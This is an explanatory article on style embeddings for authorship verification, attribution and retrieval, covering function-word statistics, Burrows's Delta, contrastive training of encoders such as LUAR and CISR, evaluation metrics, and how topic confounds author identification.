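# Style embeddings for identifying authors and detecting machine-written text

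## What a style embedding is, and the ideas it rests on

A style embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents how a text is written and, as far as possible, not what it is about. A neural network called an encoder computes the vector. Researchers use style embeddings to look for other texts by an author, to judge whether two texts have the same author, and to tell human writing from machine writing.

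Suppose a commuter texts a friend "train stuck AGAIN, gonna be late!! start w/o me" and writes to a client "My train has stopped once more, so I shall arrive late. Please begin without me." A semantic embedding, the kind of vector that search engines use to match documents by meaning, should be almost the same for both messages. Their style embeddings should be quite different, and the first message's should be close to that of "dentist moved me lol, order w/o me!!", which has nothing to do with trains.

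Real texts behave in much this way. Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, took 500 problems and the reasoning that two language models, Gemini and DeepSeek R1, had written out for each. They plotted the texts in two dimensions, once with semantic vectors and once with style vectors. In the semantic plot the two models overlap, since they were working on the same problems. In the style plot they form separate groups. (This is a picture and not a score, but it is a good picture of the idea.)

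### Style, register, idiolect, genre and dialect

In the commuter example, one person wrote both messages. Their vectors should be far apart if the aim is to tell casual from formal writing, but close together if the aim is to recognise the commuter. Which is right depends on what "style" means, and the linguist David Crystal (Crystal, in *Style*) counts the word among the "loaded" terms of language study, with senses that overlap and sometimes contradict each other.

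Wegmann and colleagues deal with this by defining style relative to an object of study, which is whatever the analyst wants to tell apart, such as a person, a social group or the novels of one decade. In their working definition, a linguistic style consists of distinctive patterns in the language use of that object, at any level from spelling and word choice to sentence structure and the organisation of a whole discourse. The patterns may correlate with meaning but should not mainly measure it. For example, someone may talk more casually about American football than about ballroom dancing and still keep some habits in both. An analyst studying individuals would look for those shared habits rather than the change in formality, which would interest an analyst studying situations.

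The habits that distinguish one person's language from other people's make up an *idiolect*. A *register*, such as legal writing or chat, is a variety of language tied to a situation, including its purpose, participants and medium. A *genre* is a conventional form of text, such as the novel or the product review. Genre and register overlap so much that *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of authorship methods, does not always distinguish the two. A *dialect* is the variety of language used in a region or by people of a particular social background. Linguists do not usually call dialects styles, but Wegmann and colleagues' definition of style does not exclude them, partly because researchers expect style encoders to respond to dialect anyway.

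Other writers define style differently. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of people editing machine-written drafts, uses an older definition by Crystal and Derek Davy, in which style is the set of habits that mark an individual as unique. Some work in natural language processing defines style more loosely and includes sentiment, so a glowing review and a damning one differ in style. Wang points out that an encoder's ability to tell formal from informal sentences does not show that it can identify authors, or vice versa.

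Linguists disagree about the idiolect, the idea that each person has a distinct version of a language. The forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard held that every native speaker has one, but conceded that nobody knew how much data it would take to characterise it. William Labov, a founder of sociolinguistics, thought that learners aim at the pattern of their community, which leaves individual variation too small to matter linguistically. Jack Grieve accepts that authorship methods work, but argues that they detect slight differences in register between authors writing in the same situation. He compared two columnists from similar backgrounds at one newspaper. One told stories about past events and recurring people, while the other explained things in heavily modified noun phrases, and the differences in their function word counts largely reflected this contrast. If Grieve is right, authorship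 methods partly detect how a writer has chosen to argue, and may fail to recognise the same writer arguing differently.

### Whether style and content can come apart

The definition above treats style as distinct from meaning, though the two can correlate. In *Style in Fiction*, a textbook on the language of novels, Short and Leech (2007) describe two traditional views on whether they can be separated. Dualists think the same content can be expressed in different styles, while monists think style and content are inseparable.

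Several arguments support the monist view that style cannot be separated from content. Wegmann and colleagues report arguments that only variants in pronunciation, such as "going" and "goin'", leave meaning unchanged, and that any change of word or construction alters what a sentence conveys. The linguist Eve Clark went further and held that any two forms must contrast in meaning. Penelope Eckert adds that style itself carries social meaning, for instance about where the speaker belongs. Some stylistic features also can occur only with certain content. *IDIOLEX* (2026), a paper on encoders for Spanish and Arabic, gives the example of double negation, which a writer may use habitually but only where there is something to negate.

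Dualists can reply that two sentences need to share only their referential meaning, which they do if they are true in exactly the same situations, whatever else they suggest about the speaker. The distinction between content and style is also hard to avoid in practice, because any program that generates text has to select both the information to give and the words to express it.

*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) offers a mathematical version of the dualist position. It considers defining content as what a text is about and style as everything else, which puts sentiment on the content side. It then trains a system to split an ordinary text embedding into a content vector and a style vector, using three penalties. One ensures that the two vectors together can reconstruct the original embedding, another ensures that texts with the same content get similar content vectors,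 and the third governs the style vectors. The paper proves that, under suitable assumptions, the separation is perfect when all three penalties reach zero. This will not persuade a monist, because the method starts by fixing what counts as content, and the dispute is over whether anyone can do that cleanly.

An encoder's separation of style from content is better treated as a matter of degree. *IDIOLEX* found only weak correlations between similarity in style and similarity in meaning, 0.09 for Spanish and 0.19 for Arabic. *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used parallel translations of the Bible to control how much content the texts in different styles share, from none to all. When the texts share all their content, a classifier cannot tell the styles apart by recognising the subject.

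### Counting small words

Representing style by numbers is much older than neural networks. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, applied the idea to the *Federalist* papers, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788. Twelve were disputed between Hamilton and Madison. Sentence length didn't distinguish the two men, because Hamilton's undisputed papers averaged 34.55 words a sentence and Madison's averaged 34.59. Words like "war" didn't help either, because their rate depends on the subject.

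Function words worked far better. These are the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that hold a sentence together whatever its topic. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in a thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

Mosteller and Wallace explain the method with a simplified example based on three words. In the example, a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains "also" four times, "an" seven times and "because" not at all.

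| Rate per 1,000 words | also | an | because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | 0.25 | 6 | 0.45 |
| Madison | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Disputed paper | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |

At these rates, "also" would appear on average 0.5 times in 2,000 words of Hamilton and once in 2,000 words of Madison. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives a probability of 0.00158 that it appears four times if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did, a ratio of about 10 to 1 for Madison. The seven uses of "an" give a ratio of 2.7 to 1 for Madison, and the missing "because" gives 1.1 to 1 for Hamilton, which is almost no evidence either way. If the words vary independently, we can multiply the ratios to get about 24 to 1 for Madison.

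The real study used 30 words and a distribution that lets the rate at which an author uses a word vary from paper to paper. It attributed all twelve disputed papers to Madison. The weakest result, for No. 55, favoured him by more than 200 to 1. The most common function words contributed more than the rare words that only one of the two men favoured. The exact odds are less reliable than their direction. For one paper of known authorship, switching between two plausible distributions changed the odds by a factor of 22,000.

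### From counts to distances

John Burrows's Delta, which dates from 2002, turns such counts into a distance between texts, and this brings it close to what an embedding does. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, set out the procedure. Take the most frequent words in a collection and compute how often each occurs in each text, relative to the text's length. From every frequency subtract the word's average across the collection, and divide by its standard deviation, the usual measure of how much a quantity varies. The result is a z-score: how unusual this text is in its use of this word. Delta is the sum of the absolute differences between the z-scores of two texts:

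Δ(D, D′) = |z₁(D) − z₁(D′)| + |z₂(D) − z₂(D′)| + … + |zₙ(D) − zₙ(D′)|

Without the division "the" and "of" would swamp everything else, and words beyond about the hundredth in frequency would hardly count.

Return to the three words, and assume a collection in which their average rates are 0.4, 5 and 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 (invented figures). The z-scores are then:

| z-score | also | an | because |
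|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | −0.3 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Madison | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Disputed paper | 3.2 | −1.5 | −1 |

The disputed paper's Delta is 6.9 from Hamilton (3.5 + 2.5 + 0.9) and 5 from Madison (3 + 1 + 1). Madison is nearer, but not by much. The paper is far from every author because it is short and its rates are extreme.

Cosine similarity gets around this by comparing the directions of two vectors and ignoring their lengths:

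cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The disputed paper's similarity is −0.61 with Hamilton and 0.70 with Madison. Both the paper and Madison's writing use "also" more and "an" less than the average text. The paper differs from the average more than Madison's writing does, but this doesn't affect the result because cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors.

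Evert and colleagues used both versions of Delta to group novels by author in English, French and German, with 75 novels by 25 authors in each language. The cosine version did better than the original however many words they used. In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) later traced the improvement to scaling every vector to length 1, which the cosine does implicitly. They concluded that the profile of deviations across the common words identifies an author, not the size of those deviations. Cosine similarity is also the standard way to compare style embeddings.

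Besides words, one can count character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, so "upon" contains the 3-grams "upo" and "pon". They capture endings, punctuation and spelling habits without any grammatical analysis, and they have proved good at telling authors apart. But they also reflect topic. Wang observes that an author whose known writings are about theatre will seem unusually fond of "th". In one experiment that Wang describes, the accuracy of a classifier based on character 3-grams fell from 100% to 44.6% when the fan fiction worlds were swapped between authors. Function words depend less on topic, but they are still affected by it. George Mikros and Eleni Argiri examined ten frequent function words in Greek newspaper articles by two journalists and found that topic had a significant effect on four of them.

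Douglas Biber's multidimensional analysis, from 1988, studies how language varies between situations instead of between authors. An analyst counts many grammatical features, mostly categories such as types of noun, verb and pronoun, in texts from many registers. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then finds which features rise and fall together. Each group of features forms a dimension, which the analyst interprets by the purpose the features serve. For example, one dimension might run from personal involvement to dense information. A text's positions on these dimensions form a small style vector that describes its register, and a person can interpret each number in it.

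### Encoders, vectors and pooling

In all these methods a person chooses which features to count, whereas a style encoder learns from examples which features to use. It is usually trained contrastively, which moves texts by the same author closer together in the vector space and texts by different authors further apart.

The encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it, so "like" gets different vectors in "I like it" and "it was, like, huge". Pooling merges the token vectors into a single vector for the text, typically of several hundred numbers. The simplest method, mean pooling, averages them. Many encoders accept a limited number of tokens, often 512. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark of 96 datasets for style embeddings, cuts longer texts at sentence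 boundaries, encodes each chunk and averages the results. LUAR, a widely used style encoder, uses learned weights to combine excerpts from several texts by the same author into one vector.

Learned features are hard to interpret. For example, nobody can say offhand what the 200th number in the vector stands for. Wegmann and colleagues note that learned features often do better than hand-picked ones, but that in forensic work an expert has to explain how a method reached its answer, which is clearly easier with a table of function words.

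### Three tasks

*Authorship verification* is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. A system that uses embeddings computes the cosine similarity of the texts' vectors and predicts the same author if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

*Authorship attribution* is the task of identifying which of several candidates wrote a text. The simplest version assumes that the true author is among the candidates. This is reasonable for the *Federalist* papers but often false elsewhere, so some systems can also answer "none of these". The task gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Wang cites a case in which the same representation was nearly 100% accurate with two candidates but 46% accurate with 10,000.

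*Author retrieval* takes a text and ranks a large collection of other texts so that those by the same author come near the top. It suits problems with too many possible authors for a list of suspects. Some text always ranks first, even when the collection contains nothing else by the author.

### How to read the scores

The usual measure for verification and for detecting machine-written text is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive case, such as a same-author pair, scores above a random negative one. Suppose two same-author pairs have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two different-author pairs have 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to compare a same-author pair with a different-author pair, and the same-author pair scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Researchers often multiply it by 100, so that 50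 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect.

Retrieval uses a different measure, the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1/r if its first correct text is at rank r, and the measure is the average score over all queries. Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. On a small retrieval task, Rivera Soto and colleagues measured 87.8 out of 100 for a version of LUAR, which put a correct text first for 83% of queries. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, scored 63.4 and used far more computation.

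AUROC can overstate how useful a detector of machine-written text is. Suppose a detector scores 5% of human texts above every machine text and the other 95% below every machine text. Its AUROC is 95. But if it is allowed to flag at most 1% of human texts, it will catch no machine texts, because any threshold low enough to catch one would also flag the 5% of human texts that score higher.

This is why some studies report AUROC(1), which covers only false-positive rates up to 1%. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags. The curve behind the AUROC plots the share of machine texts caught against this rate, as the threshold moves. Let A be the area under the part of the curve between 0 and 0.01. A perfect detector has A = 0.01, and guessing gives A = 0.00005. The usual standardization stretches this range so that guessing again scores 50 and perfection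 100:

AUROC(1) = 50 × (1 + (A − 0.00005) / (0.01 − 0.00005))

The average share of machine texts caught over this range is A/0.01. A score of 69 corresponds to A = 0.00383, so the detector catches about 38% of machine texts on average at false-positive rates up to 1%. A score of 96 corresponds to about 92%. Doubling the score and subtracting 100 gives approximately this percentage. A score of 69 would be mediocre as an AUROC but is considerably better as an AUROC(1), though the detector still misses most machine texts. At a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, the detector catches at least as large a share as the average, because the ROC curve never falls.

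## Training an encoder to recognise authors

Researchers mostly train style encoders to predict whether two texts come from the same social media account. Every post comes with an account name, so the correct answer is already known. A more direct method would be to train on millions of pairs of texts that people had marked as similar or different in style. Nobody has such a collection, and the disputes over what style means suggest that the annotators would often disagree.

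### Account names as labels

The argument for using "same author" as a stand-in for "same style" is that some writing habits last. In *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*, Andrews and Bishop (2019) point out that a user's topics, moods and interests change, while misspellings and unusual words persist for longer. An encoder trained to match someone's posts from March with their posts from October should therefore come to rely on the lasting features. Many people share any one habit, but each person's combination of habits is distinctive, so the encoder can also compare people whose writing it wasn't trained on.

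The commuter's two messages have the same author label, so the encoder is trained to give them similar vectors and should learn to ignore the change of register as far as it can.

The labels contain errors, because some people have several accounts and some accounts have several users. Andrews and Bishop expected only a little of this noise, and neural networks usually tolerate a little. Bots are another problem. To avoid most of them, Andrews and Bishop kept only accounts with between 100 and 500 comments in a month. (A side effect is that the encoder learns only from people who post a lot.)

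### From single posts to episodes

A typical comment on the discussion site Reddit is about 43 tokens long, which is rarely enough to recognise its author. Andrews and Bishop therefore grouped each user's posts into *episodes*, short runs of consecutive posts (usually 16), and trained an encoder to compute one vector per episode. They drew the episodes at random from a user's whole history, so two episodes by the same user usually came from different times. One intended use was to help moderators recognise banned users who return under new names.

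The encoder was trained as part of a classifier that had to pick the right author out of 120,601. The classifier was then discarded and the encoder's vectors were kept. The classifier needs a separate set of weights for each author, so training takes more memory and computation as the number of authors grows.

Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, avoided this with a triplet loss. It takes one episode, a second by the same author and a third by someone else, and imposes a penalty unless the first is closer to the second than to the third by at least a fixed margin. The computation required no longer depends on the number of authors, which let them train on the Million User Dataset, their collection of 300 million posts published by one million users between July 2015 and June 2016. They also varied the length of the episodes from 1 to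 16 posts, because a banned account typically has a long history and its successor only a few posts.

### LUAR step by step

LUAR, from 2021, combines these ideas with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained it on the same million Reddit users. One step of training goes as follows:

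1. Choose 128 authors at random and take two episodes from each, which makes 256 episodes.
2. Let the length of each episode vary up to 16 posts, with an average of about 13. From each post, take an excerpt of 32 consecutive tokens, starting at a random place. An episode therefore contains at most 512 tokens.
3. Run each excerpt through SBERT, an existing transformer encoder, and pool its token vectors into one vector of 768 numbers.
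4. Apply self-attention across the excerpts. This replaces each excerpt's vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the episode. The weights depend on the excerpts themselves, so a revealing post can count for more than "thanks, will try that".
5. For each of the 768 positions, keep the largest value found in any excerpt. A final layer turns the result into a vector of 512 numbers, which represents the whole episode.
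6. Compare the 256 vectors with each other, compute the loss, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it.

The two episodes by an author should come from different points in time, because that helps to separate style from passing topics (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024, *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*). SBERT is a slightly odd starting point for a style encoder, since its makers trained it to represent the meaning of sentences, but LUAR's training updates SBERT's weights along with those of the rest of the model.

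The same procedure works for long documents. A short story, for example, becomes an episode whose "posts" are its paragraphs.

### The contrastive loss

The loss measures how well each episode's vector picks out the other episode by the same author. Let sᵢₖ be the cosine similarity between episodes i and k, and let j be the match for i. The loss for episode i is

ℓᵢ = −ln [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ]

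where the sum runs over every episode in the batch except i itself, including the match. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1, and we can read it as the probability of choosing the match. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss rises as the probability falls.

Suppose the match has a similarity of 0.8, the only two non-matches have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1.

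| Compared episode | Similarity s | s/τ | exp(s/τ) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.8 | 8 | 2,981.0 | 0.952 |
| First non-match | 0.5 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.047 |
| Second non-match | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.001 |

The probability of the match is about 0.95, and the loss is −ln 0.952, or about 0.05.

Differentiating the loss shows that training pushes each non-match away from episode i in proportion to its share of the total, given in the last column. It therefore pushes the first non-match about 55 times as hard as the second. Most of the learning comes from the other authors' episodes that currently look most like episode i.

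In LUAR's real batches, each episode has one match and 254 non-matches. If all the similarities were equal, the probability of the match would be 1/255 and the loss about 5.5. LUAR uses a temperature of 0.01, which makes small differences in similarity matter much more. A non-match that trails the match by 0.05 has less than a hundredth of the match's weight, and one that trails by 0.3 has practically none. The encoder therefore learns almost entirely from episodes where some non-match scores close to the match or above it.

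When a batch contains more than two texts by an author, the loss averages over all the matching pairs. This is the general form of the *supervised contrastive loss*, which includes the triplet loss as a special case.

### What more authors add

Andrews and Bishop also created a retrieval test that later work reused. Each query is an episode of 16 Reddit posts from the first half of September 2016. The system has to find the episode by the same user among those of 111,396 users from the second half of the month. These are the results for encoders that used only the text of the posts, multiplied by 100:

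| Encoder | Training authors | Mean reciprocal rank | Right author in top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Bishop | 120,601 | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| Khan and colleagues | 1 million | 37.2 | 51.2 |
| LUAR | 1 million | 50.4 | 65.6 |

The encoder placed the right person in its top eight for two out of three queries, searching a pool as large as the population of a small city. TF-IDF, a traditional method that compares word counts and gives rare words more weight, did so for about one query in ten.

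It is harder to tell how much of the progress comes from training on more authors, because the designs changed too. Khan and colleagues thought the larger dataset was the most likely reason for their improvement. Their training data shared fewer authors with the test data than Andrews and Bishop's did (39,529 against 69,275), so this overlap can't explain the improvement. LUAR trained on the same million authors, so its further gain can't come from having more of them. When Rivera Soto, Miano and their co-authors replaced SBERT with an older type of network and kept the data, the mean reciprocal rank fell to 42.4, so the transformer accounts for about eight points.

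To measure the effect of scale, they also trained LUAR on only 100,000 of the million Reddit users and tested it on fan fiction. It put the right author in the top eight for 36.7% of queries, compared with 41.6% for the version trained on all million.

In 2024 Rivera Soto, Koch and their co-authors expanded the training data to about 5.2 million Reddit users and 3.6 billion comments. They reported that adding authors had improved both attribution and generalization in preliminary experiments. The released versions of LUAR are LUAR-MUD, which *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes as trained on the Million User Dataset, and LUAR-CRUD, which was trained on five million users. In the *STEB* benchmark, Rivera Soto and colleagues measured an average mean reciprocal rank of 75.7 for LUAR-MUD and 77.6 for LUAR-CRUD over four English retrieval datasets. On authorship verification, the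 two scored 76.5 and 76.4. Going from one million authors to five million seems to help a little with retrieval, and these results give no reason to expect much more from another fivefold increase.

### What more kinds of source add

To test whether an encoder trained on one kind of writing works on another, the LUAR paper trained separate versions on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and evaluated each on all three. The figures are the percentage of queries for which the right author ranked in the top eight.

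| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Amazon | Trained on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6 | 23.7 | 12.1 |
| Amazon | 68.9 | 82.5 | 28.9 |
| Fan fiction | 41.6 | 36.4 | 50.9 |

The version trained on Reddit achieves more than 80% of the specialised versions' performance on the domains they were trained on. The other two versions do badly on Reddit. The paper concludes that neural authorship encoders are not, in general, universal.

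Training on Reddit transfers so well partly because the dataset is large. The paper also suggests that Reddit users write about more topics, which makes topic less useful for telling them apart. As evidence, it notes that the gap between LUAR and TF-IDF, which mostly reflects topic, is much wider on Reddit than on the other two sources. This explanation is plausible, but the controlled comparison gives it less support. With 100,000 authors each, the Reddit and Amazon versions were almost equal on fan fiction (36.7% and 36.4%). The Reddit version did better only as the number of authors grew, whereas raising the number of Amazon authors from 100,000 to 500,000 in two steps brought a gain of only about 1% each time. The extra Amazon authors had also written fewer reviews each, so the two cases aren't quite comparable. Perhaps topic diversity matters mainly because it lets an encoder benefit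 from more authors.

Mixing training sources helped most when the mixture included the test source. Adding Reddit to the fan fiction data raised the result on fan fiction from 50.9% to 57.5%, and adding it to the Amazon data raised the result on Amazon from 82.5% to 84.8%. But training on Reddit alone did slightly better on fan fiction than training on Reddit and Amazon together, and it did better on Reddit than any mixture.

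*Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho, 2023) presents STAR, an encoder trained on even more varied sources. The researchers collected 4.5 million texts by about 73,000 authors from out-of-copyright books, blogs, Twitter and Reddit. Twitter supplied most of the authors and the books only 1,270, so they sampled the smaller sources more often until each source made up a quarter of the authors in training. STAR uses the supervised contrastive loss with batches of 16,384 texts. It encodes each text of up to 512 tokens separately instead of grouping texts into episodes. For Twitter, the researchers joined tweets together to fill that length.

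STAR was trained on far fewer authors than LUAR, and on the four *STEB* retrieval datasets it scores 67.0 against LUAR-CRUD's 77.6. STAR does better at sorting texts into groups and at recognising differences other than authorship, such as genre or period. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that the variety of its training data may be the reason. But STAR also started from a larger pre-trained model, and nobody has tested this explanation by training LUAR's design on STAR's data.

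Recognising authors on a new platform is even harder when they are trying to hide their identity. Andrews and Bishop fitted a small classifier on top of the text-only version of their Reddit encoder to decide whether pairs of Wikipedia accounts belonged to the same person. Editors had suspected the accounts of being sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that someone uses to support their own contributions. The classifier was right 72% of the time, against 65% for the better of two general-purpose language encoders. The test had only 54 pairs, so the difference is about four pairs.

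### What longer samples add

More writing per author helps a great deal, and much more reliably than more training authors. In *Few-Shot Detection*, Rivera Soto, Koch and their co-authors explain that a writer may be identifiable by repeated use of a rare word, but seeing the repetition takes more than a few sentences. Khan and colleagues illustrated the same point by plotting the first 16 posts of nine Reddit users. The vectors of single posts were scattered, but as they added posts to an episode, its vector settled near one place.

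Huertas-Tato and colleagues measured the effect for STAR on Reddit users absent from its training data. The table gives the percentage of correct attributions:

| Texts per author | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,616 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 46 | 21 |
| 2 | 91 | 71 | 41 |
| 4 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| 8 | 99 | 95 | 80 |

STAR does better with eight texts per author and 1,616 candidates than with one text per author and ten candidates. Each text can be up to 512 tokens long, so eight of them may amount to several pages. The case of one anonymous comment and a long list of suspects is in the top right-hand corner of this table, where STAR scores 21%.

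Longer samples also help on text unlike the training data. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) applied a Reddit-trained LUAR to blogs. Its AUROC was 0.76 when comparing one post with one other, and 0.96 when comparing five posts with five others. TF-IDF reached only 0.54, so shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain most of LUAR's performance.

### Author retrieval against a language model

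An alternative to training an encoder is to give the texts to a large language model and ask it who wrote them. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this in the small retrieval task on which LUAR beat GPT-5.2. They used 100 queries and 100 candidate authors, each represented by 16 texts from Amazon reviews. GPT-5.2 received the query and all the candidates in one prompt, with instructions to rank the candidates by writing style and a list of suggested features to consider, including punctuation, rare words, humour and misspellings.

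| | LUAR-CRUD | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right author first | 83% | 59% |
| Right author in top 8 | 95% | 69% |
| Computation (trillions of operations) | about 32 | well over 24,000 |
| Cost of API calls | none | $22 |

GPT-5.2's result is far above the 1% expected from guessing. When it was wrong, though, the right author was usually not in its top eight. This happened for 31 of the 100 queries, compared with five for LUAR-CRUD. With only 100 queries, each percentage could easily be off by several points, but a gap of 24 points is too large to be due to chance.

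The comparison of skill is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.2, which was instructed to disregard topic and content. LUAR-CRUD could use both, and they can help identify reviewers, who often buy similar things. The test also used only one language model and one prompt, adapted from a verification prompt, so it does not show that language models in general are worse judges of style.

The comparison of computation is much more robust. Rivera Soto and colleagues assumed that GPT-5.2 uses only a billion parameters at a time, a conservative lower bound, and still estimated that it needs 750 times as much computation as the encoder. An encoder processes each candidate once and stores the vector, which takes almost no time to compare with a new query, whereas a prompted model has to read every candidate again for every query. For a Reddit collection of 120,000 authors, the researchers estimate that one query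 would need more than five million tokens, but GPT-5.2 can take only 400,000. An encoder could find a shortlist for a language model to examine, but this test didn't cover that arrangement.

### When the subject gives the author away

The contrastive loss rewards any feature that two episodes by one author share and other people's episodes lack, whether that feature is style or subject matter. For example, a Reddit user might write only about bonsai trees, while the other 127 authors in the batch, chosen at random from a million, are probably writing about football, politics or video games. The encoder can then match the user's two episodes by the word "bonsai" alone.

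If an encoder can match an author's texts by subject alone, training no longer pushes it to learn other features, such as the author never capitalising "I". At LUAR's temperature of 0.01, the loss is practically zero once the subject makes the match's similarity score 0.3 higher than that of every non-match.

Drawing episodes from different times only partly prevents a model from identifying authors by topic. Khan and colleagues adopted this method because an author may discuss a single narrow topic for a short while, and a model that relied on that topic would fail later. The method helps with someone who spends one month talking about an election, but not with a bonsai grower who always writes about bonsai, because that topic is as lasting as the grower's punctuation habits.

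Andrews and Bishop tested an encoder that received no text, only the names of the subreddits in which a user had posted. Its mean reciprocal rank was 21, slightly better than the 20 of their text-only encoder. Combining text, subreddits and the hour of posting gave 52. They included the subreddits deliberately, and the extra information is useful to a moderator looking for a banned user. But interests alone could identify people about as well as the text-only encoder could from their writing, which is a problem for anyone who wants a vector that represents only style.

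LUAR doesn't receive the names of subreddits, but it can infer much the same information from the words. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024), which used LUAR on characters in novels, notes that LUAR's training doesn't force the compared texts to be on similar topics, so its vectors contain content as well as style. It is still reasonable to hope that training on a diverse set of authors will favour style, but *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) concedes that completely separating style from topic "may be beyond reach".

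How well an encoder appears to perform can depend heavily on which different-author pairs it is tested on. Wang cites a 2022 experiment by Anna Wegmann, Marijn Schraagen and Dong Nguyen that tested authorship verification on Reddit, using an encoder trained without controlling for topic. Its AUROC was 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere, but 0.58 when both authors were in the same conversation.

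LUAR-CRUD shows a similar decline in *STEB*, on tests of whether neighbouring passages have the same author. It scores 86.6 on the easy version, where topic can help, and 61.2 on the hard version, where it can't. E5, a semantic encoder with no training in authorship, scores higher than LUAR-CRUD on the easy version (88.5) but no better than guessing on the hard one (48.2). LUAR-CRUD has therefore learned something about authors beyond their subjects, though much less than its score on the easy version suggests. The obvious remedy is to train with non-matches on the same topic, so that the encoder has to distinguish the bonsai grower from other bonsai growers.

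## Training methods that separate style from topic

A single non-match on the same topic can raise the contrastive loss considerably. In the earlier worked example, the match had a similarity of 0.8, the non-matches had 0.5 and 0.1, and the loss was about 0.05. Suppose the nearer non-match is now an episode by another bonsai grower, with a similarity of 0.75:

| Compared episode | Similarity s | s/τ | exp(s/τ) | Share of total |
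|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.8 | 8 | 2,981.0 | 0.622 |
| Another bonsai grower | 0.75 | 7.5 | 1,808.0 | 0.377 |
| A football fan | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.001 |

The loss rises to −ln 0.622, or about 0.47, and training pushes the nearer non-match away eight times as hard as before. Both growers use the word "bonsai", so the encoder can't reduce this loss with it and has to find some other difference.

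A *hard negative* is a pair of texts by different authors on the same topic, and a *hard positive* is a pair by one author on different topics, which the encoder can't match by subject. Such pairs are hard to find among millions of texts without topic labels. Every method below uses a substitute for these labels, and the choice of substitute affects what the encoder learns to treat as style.

### Non-matches from the same conversation

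In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) used conversations as the stand-in for topic, since people replying to each other usually discuss the same thing. Later papers call their encoder CISR, after the "content-independent style representations" in the subtitle.

The training data consists of 210,000 triplets of Reddit posts from 2018, each with an anchor post, a match by the same author and a non-match by someone else. There are three versions of the data, in which the non-match comes from the same conversation as the anchor, from the same subreddit or from anywhere. The anchors and matches stay the same, so the versions differ almost only in their non-matches.

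CISR uses a triplet loss with a margin of 0.5, which has no temperature:

loss = max(0, cos(anchor, non-match) − cos(anchor, match) + 0.5)

If the match scores 0.8, a non-match that scores 0.1 gives a loss of 0, one at 0.5 gives 0.2, and one at 0.75 gives 0.45. Here too, the encoder learns only from non-matches that score close to the match.

The table gives the AUROC for authorship verification on new authors.

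| Non-matches in training | Tested on same conversation | Tested on same subreddit | Tested on any posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Same subreddit | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Anywhere | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

(The 0.79 given earlier for an encoder without topic control came from a variant that learned from pairs instead of triplets.)

The conversation version scores 0.06 lower than the encoder without topic control on the easiest test but 0.11 higher on the hardest, and its score hardly varies across the three tests. The subreddit version does almost as well on this measure, but on a direct test of style against content, which the next section explains, the conversation version scored 0.42, the subreddit version 0.32 and the encoder without topic control 0.24.

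Wegmann and colleagues drew CISR's matches at random from posts by the anchor's author, though later papers sometimes describe them as texts on a different topic. All of the non-matches came from the same conversation as the anchor, compared with 27% of the matches. An encoder could exploit this difference by treating similar content as a sign of *different* authors. The researchers doubted that CISR had done so, because its results barely change when the non-matches can come from any conversation, whereas the results of such an encoder should change considerably.

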